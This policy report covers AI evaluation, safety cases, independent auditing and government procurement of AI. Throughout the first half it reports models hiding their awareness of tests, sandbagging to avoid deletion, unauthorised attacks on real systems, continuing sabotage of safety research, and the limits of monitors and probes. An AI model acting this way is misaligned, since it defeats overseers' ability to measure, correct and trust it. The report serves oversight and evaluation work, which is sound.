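Newer models are often good at recognising tests, and testers measure this evaluation awareness in several ways. UK AISI measured how often Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified a test and how often it disclosed that it had (summarised in IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*). Anthropic has used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for signs that awareness of a test affected a choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) gives those results. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports how often a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends.

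| Model | What the testers measured | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Correctly identified a test | 80% (predecessor: 72%) |
| Opus 4.6 | Disclosed that it was aware of a test | 2.3% (predecessor: 11%) |
| Opus 5 | Awareness shaped a choice | 32% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Awareness shaped a choice | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | Awareness shaped a choice | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | Awareness shaped a choice | 43% |
| Mythos 5.2, pre-release | Considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation | 96% |

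The 96 percent figure makes good behaviour in such tests less convincing, though it does not mean that the model was sure it was in a test, or that it changed its behaviour 96 percent of the time. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 percent of the situations it considers real and never in those it suspects are tests. If it suspects 96 percent of tests, the testers will see misbehaviour in only 0.04 × 2 = 0.08 percent of runs, or once in 1,250 runs instead of once in 50.

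Believing that it is being tested can also make a model behave worse. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, re-created the July incident in which the model targeted a real software project during a UK AISI test. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Officials therefore can't assume that a model will always behave better in a test than in real use.

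Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, makes a model look less capable than it is. IAPS describes a test in which a model worked out the correct answers but submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had told it to preserve itself. Sandbagging is hard to distinguish from a real lack of ability. UK AISI compared ten ways of detecting it in models that researchers had made to underperform. *AI Safety at the Frontier* notes that some methods failed to bring out the hidden ability, and that naturally arising sandbagging may be easier or harder to detect than the artificial kind.

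The best way to learn how much test awareness matters is to run the same task in a realistic version and an obviously artificial one, then compare the results. If the behaviour is the same, awareness matters less. cheema criticises Anthropic for reporting how often Mythos 5.2 was aware of a test but saying little about how this changed its behaviour. The criticism is fair, because an official can't correct a test result without knowing the size or even the direction of the error.

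Outsiders will find it difficult to determine for themselves whether a model knew it was being tested. Reading a model's internal activity requires access that governments rarely have, and Apollo Research (2026) warns that more capable models are likely to be better at concealing their awareness of tests. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) found that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. Records of how a model behaves in ordinary use are a useful check because they don't depend on a test that convincingly imitates real life.

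### When testers disagree

CAISI put V4 Pro's lag at eight months, while UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* gives a figure of four to seven months. Both can be right, because CAISI combined scores from several fields and UK AISI looked only at hacking.

Smaller choices can matter even more. The Princeton researchers' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* gives the example of an agent that succeeds on 70 percent of its attempts at a task. If each attempt is independent and the agent gets five, three reasonable scoring rules give very different results:

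| Rule for counting the task as solved | Chance that it counts |
|---|---|
| The first attempt succeeds | 70% |
| At least one of five succeeds | 1 − 0.3⁵ = 99.8% |
| All five succeed | 0.7⁵ = 17% |

The second rule suits an official worried about an attacker who has plenty of time and only has to succeed once. The third suits a hospital that needs the right answer every time. The Princeton researchers also found that models could fail when someone reworded an instruction without changing its meaning, so two testers can get different scores by phrasing the same task differently.

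When CAISI sets token budgets for agents, it counts text that the model reads repeatedly at a much lower rate, while UK AISI counts every token in full. A budget of 1 million tokens in a CAISI report can therefore allow more work than the same budget in a UK AISI report.

Developers and testers can interpret the same test runs differently. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) accepts that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of the institute's 43 runs. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both sides found it the most aggressive model they tested, but they disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they were aware of the test. An improvement due to training should carry over to ordinary use, but one due to test awareness may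 not.

When testers disagree about a model, joint testing can show how much of the disagreement comes from their methods. Britain and the United States agreed in April 2024 to test models together. They jointly evaluated an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 that year, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026. In 2025, testing bodies from Asia, Africa, Europe, Australia and Canada took part in a larger exercise, mainly to learn how to test agents rather than to rank models. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on cybersecurity.

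If two teams run the same model with the same tasks, settings and scoring but get different results, one of them may have made a mistake, or the result may vary by chance. If their results match until one team changes the budget, they can tell how much the budget matters. Joint testing is less useful for finding errors that both teams share. Teams that use the same leaked questions will get the same inflated score, so it also helps if each team runs some tests of its own.

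### What a result can support

If the test questions were new to the model and someone checked for cheating, a high capability score is good evidence that the model can do the tasks in the test. The developer can't dismiss the score by citing a small budget or sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), because both would have lowered it. But the score is weaker evidence of how often the model will succeed in ordinary use, especially if the model had many attempts and learned which answers were right.

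A low score on a capability test is weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability than a high score is that it has one. The low score is more convincing if it stopped rising well before the testing budget ran out, the testers had switched off the safeguards, and they found no sign that the model had deliberately underperformed. Even then, the conclusion applies only to the tools and methods available at the time. An official deciding whether a model could help an attacker should therefore require more evidence to conclude that it can't than to conclude that it can.

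Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a safety test as important evidence of a problem, even if the model thought the situation was simulated. In their experiments, the model often had no valid reason to believe that the people were simulated, so it might make the same mistake about real people. However, a single incident doesn't show how common the behaviour is.

A test that finds no cases of a problem only puts a likely upper limit on how often the problem occurs. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no cases in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is about 5 percent when p is 3/n, so 300 clean runs are good evidence that the rate is below 1 percent. A rate below 1 percent could still mean thousands of cases in a million uses. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use, which is doubtful if it can usually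 detect signs that it is being tested.

The limit also applies only to the situation tested. In April 2026, UK AISI found no examples of models sabotaging safety research unprompted. But in a separate test of whether models would continue sabotage already under way, Mythos Preview did so 7 percent of the time. The first finding was accurate, but it would have been wrong to conclude from it that the model won't sabotage research.

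## Checking claims that a model is safe

A company that calls a model low-risk is making a claim about events that have mostly never happened, such as a model sabotaging its developer's research or helping someone build a weapon. No benchmark can establish that the risk is low. To show that a model attempts something catastrophic less than once in a million tasks, testers would need about three million realistic runs with no such attempt. Even then, the result wouldn't cover who can use the model, whether its filters are on, or whether anyone is monitoring its use.

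Companies therefore have to argue that the risk is low. They usually argue that the model can't do the harm, that it wouldn't do it, or that something would stop it. Any one of these premises would be enough if it were certain, but none is, so companies combine them. Engineers call a structured argument like this, with evidence for every step, a safety case.

### One argument and its premises

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains a detailed example. One section covers misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic makes eight claims there, mainly about Mythos 5 and a model it calls Model 2. Six of the claims fit the three premises.

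| Premise | Anthropic's claims | Evidence that bears on them | How the premise could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model can't | It is unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly | Capability tests | The model hides an ability, or a larger model suddenly gains one |
| It wouldn't | Harm from known misalignment is low, and severe misalignment is unlikely to have gone unnoticed | Experience with earlier models, study of the training process, tests of behaviour | The model behaves well because it suspects a test |
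| It would be stopped | Safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe | Monitoring records, code reviews, tests of the barriers around the model | A safeguard is off, or misses what matters |

The remaining two claims are that Anthropic has thought of the important ways harm could occur, and that it is unlikely that anyone deliberately made the model misaligned. Testing the model does little to support either claim. Checking the first requires outside critics who look for any the company missed, and checking the second requires security records.

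Anthropic's wording shows that its argument is weakest for a model with misalignment that runs through all its behaviour and that nobody has noticed. The company thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe in that case, so it relies heavily on its claim that such misalignment is very unlikely. It supports this claim with four kinds of evidence, each of which shows the misalignment to be only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Combining weaker evidence into a stronger conclusion is reasonable if the sources are independent. Two independent sources that each cut the odds to a fifth would together cut them to a twenty-fifth. But if both depend on models behaving honestly when watched, the same mistake could undermine both, and together they may cut the odds to only slightly below a fifth.

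The three premises can depend on each other too. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a model can do serious covert harm, a 5 percent chance that it would, and a 30 percent chance that the safeguards would fail. Multiplying these gives a risk of 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.3, or 0.3 percent. However, a model that can act covertly is also better at hiding its aims from testers and slipping past monitors, so the last two chances may be higher for such a model. If they are 20 and 70 percent, the risk is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.7, or 2.8 percent, about nine times as high. An official reading a risk report should therefore check whether the company estimated each premise on the assumption that the earlier ones had failed.

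### What METR concluded in October 2026

The testing organisation METR published a review of this argument on 20 October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". A year earlier, METR had also received a draft critique by one of Anthropic's own teams, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. Anthropic had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

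METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and not because METR trusted the safeguards or the alignment training. That conclusion is unlikely to hold for long, since developers are working hard to increase those capabilities. If the next model could cause catastrophic harm, Anthropic will have to rely on its claims about safeguards and alignment training, which METR found less convincing.

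Jurkovic and colleagues called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. METR (2026) had also warned in March that evaluation awareness might weaken the tests Anthropic used to show that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, behaved as intended.

The public version of the August report left out examples that affected METR's view of the third premise. After seeing them, the reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would probably have trusted the monitoring too much.

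Two failures at Anthropic show why a safeguard's design is not enough evidence that it works. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company had to correct its earlier rating of a risk as very low because a safeguard it was counting on had not been running. Contractors also exploited a flaw on the same platforms to reach models outside their assigned work. One was Mythos Preview, which was open to them for about two weeks without filters to block dangerous biology. Anthropic learned of the problem from an outside tip and contained it within 90 minutes. The filters could have passed a laboratory test perfectly without either failure being detected.

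The other case shows that an outside review can help before the reviewer has written anything. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems. In August, while gathering material for METR, staff found transcripts that the search had missed. These contained a fourth incident, from January, which the company described in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

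### More access, less published evidence

METR had much deeper access when it examined another part of the August report, on the risk that AI systems will speed up AI research so much that people lose control of it. In February, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had found that the company did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

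The private and public versions of the August report also gave different impressions of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In public, the company said the increase was "not yet by a factor of 2", which was accurate but hid how close the estimate was to two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version with a central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said that exceeding two seemed plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

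Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning about the speed-up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is reasonable, because publishing a method for faster AI research could increase the risk under review. METR was still able to state its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. But METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust its judgement as well as its honesty.

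Redaction had been less of a problem when METR had less access to company information. METR (2026) reported only five redactions in a February risk report on Opus 4.6, four of them to protect intellectual property. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR said that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. Deeper access gives evaluators better evidence, but it also means they see more information that companies don't want published.

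Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify, so outside investigators should concentrate on producing evidence. Cotra wants evaluators to publish as much of their evidence as possible so that rival companies can copy methods that work, independent scientists can join the debate over standards, and everyone can see which evaluators do good work. Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable. The November assessment, which dealt with a company's most valuable research, fell far short of this transparency.

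### Who should do the checking

| Checker | Access | Who controls publication | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government staff | Usually the model, rarely internal records | The government | Few staff, and political superiors with an interest in the result |
| Embedded evaluators | Internal tools and data, within agreed limits | The evaluator, subject to company redactions | The company can end the arrangement |
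| Auditors the company pays | Whatever the contract allows | Usually set by the contract | An unwelcome finding can cost them a client |
| Private verifiers with a government licence | Whatever the law or licence requires | The law or licence | Developers may seek out the most lenient one |

Government staff can see classified information about weapons and hostile states, which private evaluators usually can't. They also don't depend on AI companies for business. However, the company holds most of the evidence for the second and third premises, and American and British officials have no general right to see it.

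On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving an embedded team from METR access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six evaluators have company equipment, office space and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto their findings, as Boero (2026) noted in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require narrow redactions. The jointly signed White House Accord on Super Intelligence commits companies to working with outside auditors or evaluators, though these may not all get the same terms. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish.

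OpenAI announced its own arrangement in mid-November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). It covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire, each within an agreed scope. The four organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. A warning about a model's risks is much less useful if it's delayed until after the release.

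Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison, arguing that METR has too few staff, isn't independent enough and has only authority that Anthropic can take away. Gyges is right about authority. Bank supervisors can order a bank to change its practices, and the bank can't remove them. METR can't give Anthropic orders, and it can publish its findings only as long as Anthropic gives it access.

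Gyges goes too far in concluding that METR therefore can't be a meaningful check. An evaluator that only wanted to please Anthropic would hardly have said that the company's evidence was inadequate, or that it might have crossed its own warning line. These findings give officials specific questions to ask, though METR can't make the company act on the answers.

### Conflicts of interest

An evaluator with no financial ties to a company can still be close to people who work there. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it for money, but that doesn't cover friendships. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. AI safety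 is a small field, so applying that rule strictly would disqualify some of the people who know most about it. Disclosing these ties lets readers judge the conflict of interest but doesn't remove it.

When a company pays its own auditor, a strict auditor may lose the client to a lenient one. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes mandatory disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors, and standard contract terms that make it harder to shop for a favourable auditor. It also recommends experiments with other ways of paying auditors. If a levy on developers funded the audits and a public body chose the auditor, a developer could not replace an auditor for giving an unfavourable verdict.

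Officials also need to check what an existing certificate covers. Anthropic and OpenAI both hold certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) explains that this standard covers whether management processes exist. A company can have excellent processes on paper even if nobody understands its model.

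Governments could also license private verifiers and require developers to use them. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 2026 proposal along these lines by Hadfield and Clark. Such a verifier would have a legal right of access to developers, which METR lacks, and could pay higher salaries than a government. But if developers choose among several licensed verifiers, the verifiers again have an incentive to be lenient. Licensing protects the public only if the government monitors the verifiers and is willing to revoke their licences.

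Brundage and colleagues suggest that a nonprofit supervise AI auditors in this way, with the government approving its standards. They base this proposal on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Several contributors to their paper work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would get more work if governments adopted its proposals. That is a reason to look for other evidence that audits are worth the cost, such as the transcripts found at Anthropic.

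### Four levels of assurance

An audit can involve anything from a few days with a company's documents to months inside its offices. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. The last column below gives the kind of error that auditors should be able to rule out with the access each level provides.

| Level | What the auditors can do | What they could rule out |
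|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Check a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | Errors in its claims about that system, if the information is honest and complete |
| AAL-2 | Spend months with non-public material and interview staff | A safety policy that exists on paper but that staff don't follow |
| AAL-3 | Take less on trust and examine more of the company's systems and processes | Serious problems outside the material the company chose to show |
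| AAL-4 | Verify the company's claims without relying on its honesty | Deception by the company that is large enough to matter |

The paper describes AAL-1 as the peak of current practice, recommends it for frontier AI generally and sets AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Nobody can yet carry out audits at the two highest levels. METR's October review depended entirely on a document that Anthropic wrote, so it could not have ruled out an important omission. The November assessment used extensive internal data and was closer to AAL-2. Neither review could rule out a determined effort to deceive, and officials should not assume that either did.

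An audit can also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse automatically when those conditions change. METR's October review appeared more than three months after 15 July, the date covered by the material it reviewed. A buyer who relied on it for a model released in November would need reason to think the new model was no more capable and the monitoring no worse.

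### Too few people who can do it

All of these arrangements compete for the same people. A good auditor has to understand how models are trained, how tests fail and how companies make decisions, and AI companies pay far more for those skills than nonprofits or governments do. METR is now an embedded evaluator at both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it can compare them, but any blind spot it has will affect its assessments of both.

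Rules against conflicts of interest would worsen the shortage of auditors at first. A waiting period before a company researcher can become an auditor, for example, keeps out people with the right experience. Brundage and colleagues suggest several ways to increase the supply, including tiered accreditation with endorsements for specialities. Groups of organisations could also share an audit, so that a biosecurity specialist wouldn't need to know how to inspect a data centre. These measures would take time, and a law that immediately required audits of every frontier model would probably produce many weak audits.

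Models are also doing more of the work. By August 2026 Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's research and development tasks, meaning it completed most of the work from a broad request while a person supervised. If nobody understands what the model produced, human approval is weak evidence that someone would stop it from causing harm. Bodkin and colleagues propose that embedded auditors test whether staff understand the work. The auditors would pick a piece of research and question the staff responsible, who couldn't use AI during the interview. If the staff failed, work on that piece would stop until they could explain it. After repeated failures, the unit could lose its right to release anything.

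This idea is practical because auditors don't have to read millions of lines of code. But it hasn't been tried at a frontier company, and a team could understand its code perfectly and still train a model with aims that nobody had noticed.

### What tests of behaviour can't verify

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that more auditors alone won't solve the problem. Laws increasingly require evidence that a model has no hidden objectives and won't escape control, they say, but most evaluators can only observe what the model does. A model that hides an objective throughout a test behaves the same in that test as one without it.

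Suppose an official thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a model has a hidden objective. If a model with a hidden objective would always behave well in tests, a clean result is equally likely whether or not the model has one, so the estimate should stay at 10 percent however many tests the model passes. If such a model had a 50 percent chance of revealing its objective in a test, one clean result would lower the estimate to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.9), or about 5 percent. How much a clean result should lower the estimate therefore depends on how well the model can hide its objective, which the test doesn't measure.

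Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests work well for narrower claims, such as whether a model has a given ability or treats groups of people differently. To check for hidden objectives, they want evidence from inside the model. One method is a linear probe, a simple program that learns to recognise patterns in a model's internal activity. In one study they cite, probes caught 95 to 99 percent of deceptive responses and wrongly flagged 1 percent of honest ones.

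Those rates are impressive, but the probe would be less useful for monitoring if deception were rare. If 100 of a million responses were deceptive, it would catch nearly all of them but also raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only about 1 percent of its warnings would be right. Seth and Sankarapu agree that this kind of research can't yet close the gap alone. They propose adding it to the voluntary access that evaluators already have and limiting how much weight legal texts give to behavioural evidence.

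A good reply to part of their argument is that a company doesn't have to prove its model has no hidden objectives if it can show that the model couldn't act on them or that something would stop it. Behavioural tests can support both claims. In one method, which Bodkin and colleagues attribute to Chan and others, staff direct an AI system to sabotage an experiment and see whether the company's monitors catch it. The result doesn't depend on knowing the model's objectives. California's SB 53 also doesn't require proof that a model has no hidden objectives, because it is a disclosure law.

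The reply works best while models are weak. METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion mainly because model capabilities were limited, and that premise gets harder to defend with each new generation. The monitors then have to catch a model that is better at evading them than the one that played the saboteur in the exercise. Officials can prepare by asking companies now which premise their risk claim depends on most, and what evidence they would offer if that premise failed.

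## Testing and contract terms in government purchasing

A public agency that buys AI can ask for more than the law entitles a regulator to demand, because a supplier that refuses doesn't get the contract. The agency can insist on test access, error logs, notice of changes and the right to stop using the product. For example, California's law did not require anyone to report the attack on Hugging Face, but an agency's contract could require the supplier to report every unauthorised action by an AI agent within a day.

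Purchasing gives governments leverage only over companies that want their business, and agencies mostly test whether a system meets their own needs, not whether it endangers the wider public. A supplier worth hundreds of billions of dollars may also reject terms it dislikes, since it can afford to lose the contract.

### The American rules

The White House's Office of Management and Budget set the general rules in two April 2025 memoranda. M-25-21, on using AI, requires agencies to test "high-impact" systems before using them, assess their likely effects and monitor them afterwards. A system is high-impact if its output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency's chief AI officer can waive these requirements. M-25-22, on buying AI, requires contracts to let the agency monitor the product, protect the agency from dependence on one supplier,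 and stop the supplier from training commercial models on non-public government data without consent. Neither memorandum applies to national security systems.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that the whole government can use, has added a standard clause for AI based on large language models. After two rounds of public comment, GSA issued the clause as a "deviation" from its own regulations, which lets it apply before formal rulemaking, as Will reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026). The clause took effect on 19 October 2026. It covers AI that the government buys, but generally not AI that contractors use only internally. It overrides a supplier's terms of service where the two conflict, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*.

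### Stating the need and asking for evidence

Suppose a benefits agency wants software that reads income figures from scanned claim forms. It should first write down which forms and languages the software must handle, what counts as an error and how often its own clerks make one. If clerks misread 2 percent of forms, software with a 1 percent error rate would be an improvement, but it might save no time or money if clerks still had to check every figure.

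The agency can then ask bidders for their test results, including the model version, the documents they used and who marked the tests. Suppliers' evidence is often uneven. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) cites a review of 18 companies that sell hiring tests, which found large differences in how they validated their products. It also cites a study of New York City's law on automated hiring tools. Only 5 percent of the employers studied had published an audit, and 96 percent of those audits reported passing results. Employers with worse results may have kept them private, so a buyer should ask for the results of every test the supplier has run, not only the best one.

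### A trial on the agency's own work

Federal agencies can try several companies' models on USAi, a shared platform that GSA launched in 2025. It includes evaluation tools, and GSA says it lets staff find useful products before they buy. NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) announced an agreement under which the government's AI testing centre helps GSA and other agencies measure performance and security in their own work. According to MeriTalk, the centre's tasks include hands-on testing and choosing and interpreting benchmarks. The centre and GSA also planned guidelines for testing before deployment and tools for measuring performance afterwards. The centre's budget is too small for it to test every purchase, so its most useful contribution is probably methods that agencies can apply themselves.

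The platform was originally free, but GSA decided to charge for it, according to GovWin IQ's *The Latest Federal AI Developments Impacting Contractors*. A fee gives small agencies a reason to skip the trial, although a bad purchase would usually cost them much more than the fee.

The agency should draw a random sample of claim forms from last year's files and keep it from the bidders. Two clerks should agree on the right figure for each form before the software reads it. Otherwise the software's answer may influence them, and they may overlook its mistakes. The bidder should supply the same version for the trial that it will deliver under the contract.

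### Working out an acceptance test

An acceptance test sets the result a product must achieve before the agency pays for it. Suppose a supplier claims that its software misreads at most 1 percent of forms, and the agency tests 300 forms and finds no errors. The 95 percent upper bound on the error rate is then about 1 percent (3/*n*, where *n* is the number of forms tested). A system that misreads 1 percent of forms would have only a 5 percent chance of passing.

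The test is much less fair to a good product. A system with a true error rate of 0.2 percent is five times better than the supplier claims, but its chance of getting through 300 forms without a mistake is 0.998³⁰⁰, or about 55 percent. It would therefore fail about 45 percent of the time. The agency can fix this by testing more forms and allowing a few errors:

| Forms tested | Errors allowed | Chance that a 1% system passes | Chance that a 0.2% system fails |
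|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 5% | 45% |
| 630 | 2 | 5% | 13% |
| 1,050 | 5 | 5% | 2% |

All three tests protect the agency equally well against accepting a bad system. The longer tests mainly reduce the risk of rejecting a good system, so they make sense when few suppliers are bidding or a new tender would be expensive.

The contract must also limit retakes. A supplier whose system has a 1 percent error rate has a 5 percent chance of passing the test once, but a 40 percent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of passing at least once in ten attempts on fresh samples. An overall result can also hide a high error rate on one type of form. If 30 of the 300 forms are handwritten, a test with no errors shows only that the error rate on handwritten forms is below about 10 percent. An agency that worries about a particular group of claimants needs a large enough sample of that group's forms.

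Some claims would take too long to test this way. To support a claim of one error in 100,000, the agency would need about 300,000 forms without an error. At two minutes a form, checking them would take 10,000 hours, or roughly six years of one clerk's work. The agency could instead test a weaker claim that it has time to check, keep human review for the most serious decisions and start with a small share of its cases. It shouldn't accept "99.999 percent accurate" in a bid just because nobody can disprove it.

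### Contract terms, monitoring and exit

A product that passes testing in March can perform worse by June because suppliers update their models. GSA's clause addresses some of this risk, but agencies still have to settle some details.

| Subject | GSA's clause | What the agency should also settle |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | The supplier has 7 days to report a material change that materially worsens bias, safeguards or performance | Which version it is buying, and a new acceptance test before any major update |
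| Breaches | The supplier has 72 hours to report a material violation of the clause | Whether it must also report near misses |
| Testing | The government may run automated assessments of the model | Who pays if the product fails |
| Suspension | The government may suspend use at any time | How staff will do the work in the meantime |
| Exit | After termination for cause, the supplier's liability for shutdown costs is capped at 25% of the order | Who moves the data, and in what format |

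The notice period alone is a weak protection, because the supplier is the first to judge whether a change is "material", and the agency may have used a worse model for a week before hearing about it. Repeating the acceptance test on each new version would catch a decline that the supplier hadn't noticed or didn't think worth reporting.

Monitoring after purchase can be simple. If clerks recheck 100 random forms a week, in four weeks they will find about two errors if the system's error rate is 0.5 percent and about eight if it is 2 percent. Eight errors would justify a proper retest, though two would prove little.

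The cap on shutdown costs matters most for large systems. If a $2 million order goes wrong, the supplier pays at most $500,000 towards shutting the system down, and the agency pays the rest. An agency that has kept its old process running for a few months can return to it when it uses its right of suspension, but one that has dismissed the clerks may have to keep a product it knows is faulty.

### How Britain does it

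Under Britain's Procurement Act 2023, in force since February 2025, public bodies must generally set at least three performance indicators for contracts above £5 million and publish the supplier's results at least once a year. One indicator could be an accuracy target for AI software, and later buyers could then see whether the product met it. GSA's clause has no such requirement, and although American agencies also rate their contractors, they share those ratings only within government. However, many small AI purchases and pilots fall below the British threshold.

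British departments must publish records of the algorithmic tools they use in decisions that affect the public. These records describe each tool, its supplier and its known risks. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found that departments had published only 33 by January 2025.

### What auditors have found

Auditors in several places have found agencies that knew too little about what they were buying. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, reported in 2023 that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance on buying AI. In January 2026 it found that four large buyers, including the Pentagon and GSA, weren't systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases. If an agency doesn't record why a product failed, it or another agency may buy something similar.

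Barcelona Activa, Barcelona's public employment agency, used a commercial platform, TalentClue, to find candidates for employers' vacancies. Galdón-Clavell's audit found that the agency had no access to the platform's method of matching and ranking people or to any fairness tests the supplier had run. The agency also had no record of the candidates the search left out.

The audit covered about 497,000 records of candidates and vacancies from 2017 to 2022. Overall, men and women did about equally well, but in mid-salary jobs the shortlisting rate for women was 79 percent of the rate for men. Nobody aged 55 or over appeared in the pipeline, although that group made up 15.6 percent of the city's labour force. The records didn't include qualifications or experience, so these gaps don't prove discrimination. The auditor also couldn't tell how much the software and the staff who chose the search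 terms each contributed to the gaps. A contract that required the supplier to log excluded candidates and hand over its fairness tests would have made that question much easier to answer.

The EU's AI Act will require suppliers of hiring systems to manage such risks, but in May 2026 lawmakers agreed to delay the deadline for high-risk systems to December 2027. Until then, European agencies have to get much of this evidence through their contracts.

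### Discounts, dependence and size

In August 2025 GSA's OneGov programme, which negotiates discounts for the whole government, agreed to buy ChatGPT and Claude for $1 per agency and Google's Gemini for 47 cents. These prices let agencies experiment at little expense, but they remove the main reason for a careful evaluation, since agencies don't convene a panel to approve a $1 purchase. If the price later rises to $20 per user per month, an agency with 10,000 users will pay $2.4 million a year, and by then its staff may rely on the product. The agency should therefore run its acceptance test during the discount period, while it can still leave easily.

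Using several suppliers also reduces an agency's dependence on any one of them. GovWin IQ describes a Pentagon agreement with eight companies for classified work as a protection against lock-in. Having several suppliers helps only if the agency can move its work between them, which requires portable data and a test set that the agency owns and can give to the next bidder.

Large companies find these arrangements easier to use. GSA did not sign a direct OneGov deal with a small business until October 2026, when it signed one with the Maryland firm (US)AI (Konkel, *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business*, 2026). Small companies can rarely afford to sell to a whole government for a dollar. Long contract terms also cost them proportionately more, because they need roughly the same legal advice as a large rival for a much smaller sale. PSC (2026), a trade group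 for federal contractors, asked GSA to phase in its clause and warned that the duties to pass terms on to subcontractors were unworkable for developers of open-weight models. GSA later narrowed those duties to cover only subcontractors that handle government data.

### Purchasing power for other ends

A government can use its contracts to change how companies behave, even where no law requires the change. A July 2025 executive order tells agencies to buy only language models that follow "unbiased AI principles". The aim is reasonable where it concerns accuracy, since officials need correct answers whatever the political implications. But there is no agreed test for ideological neutrality, and a supplier can't prove that it meets a standard officials may interpret as they like.

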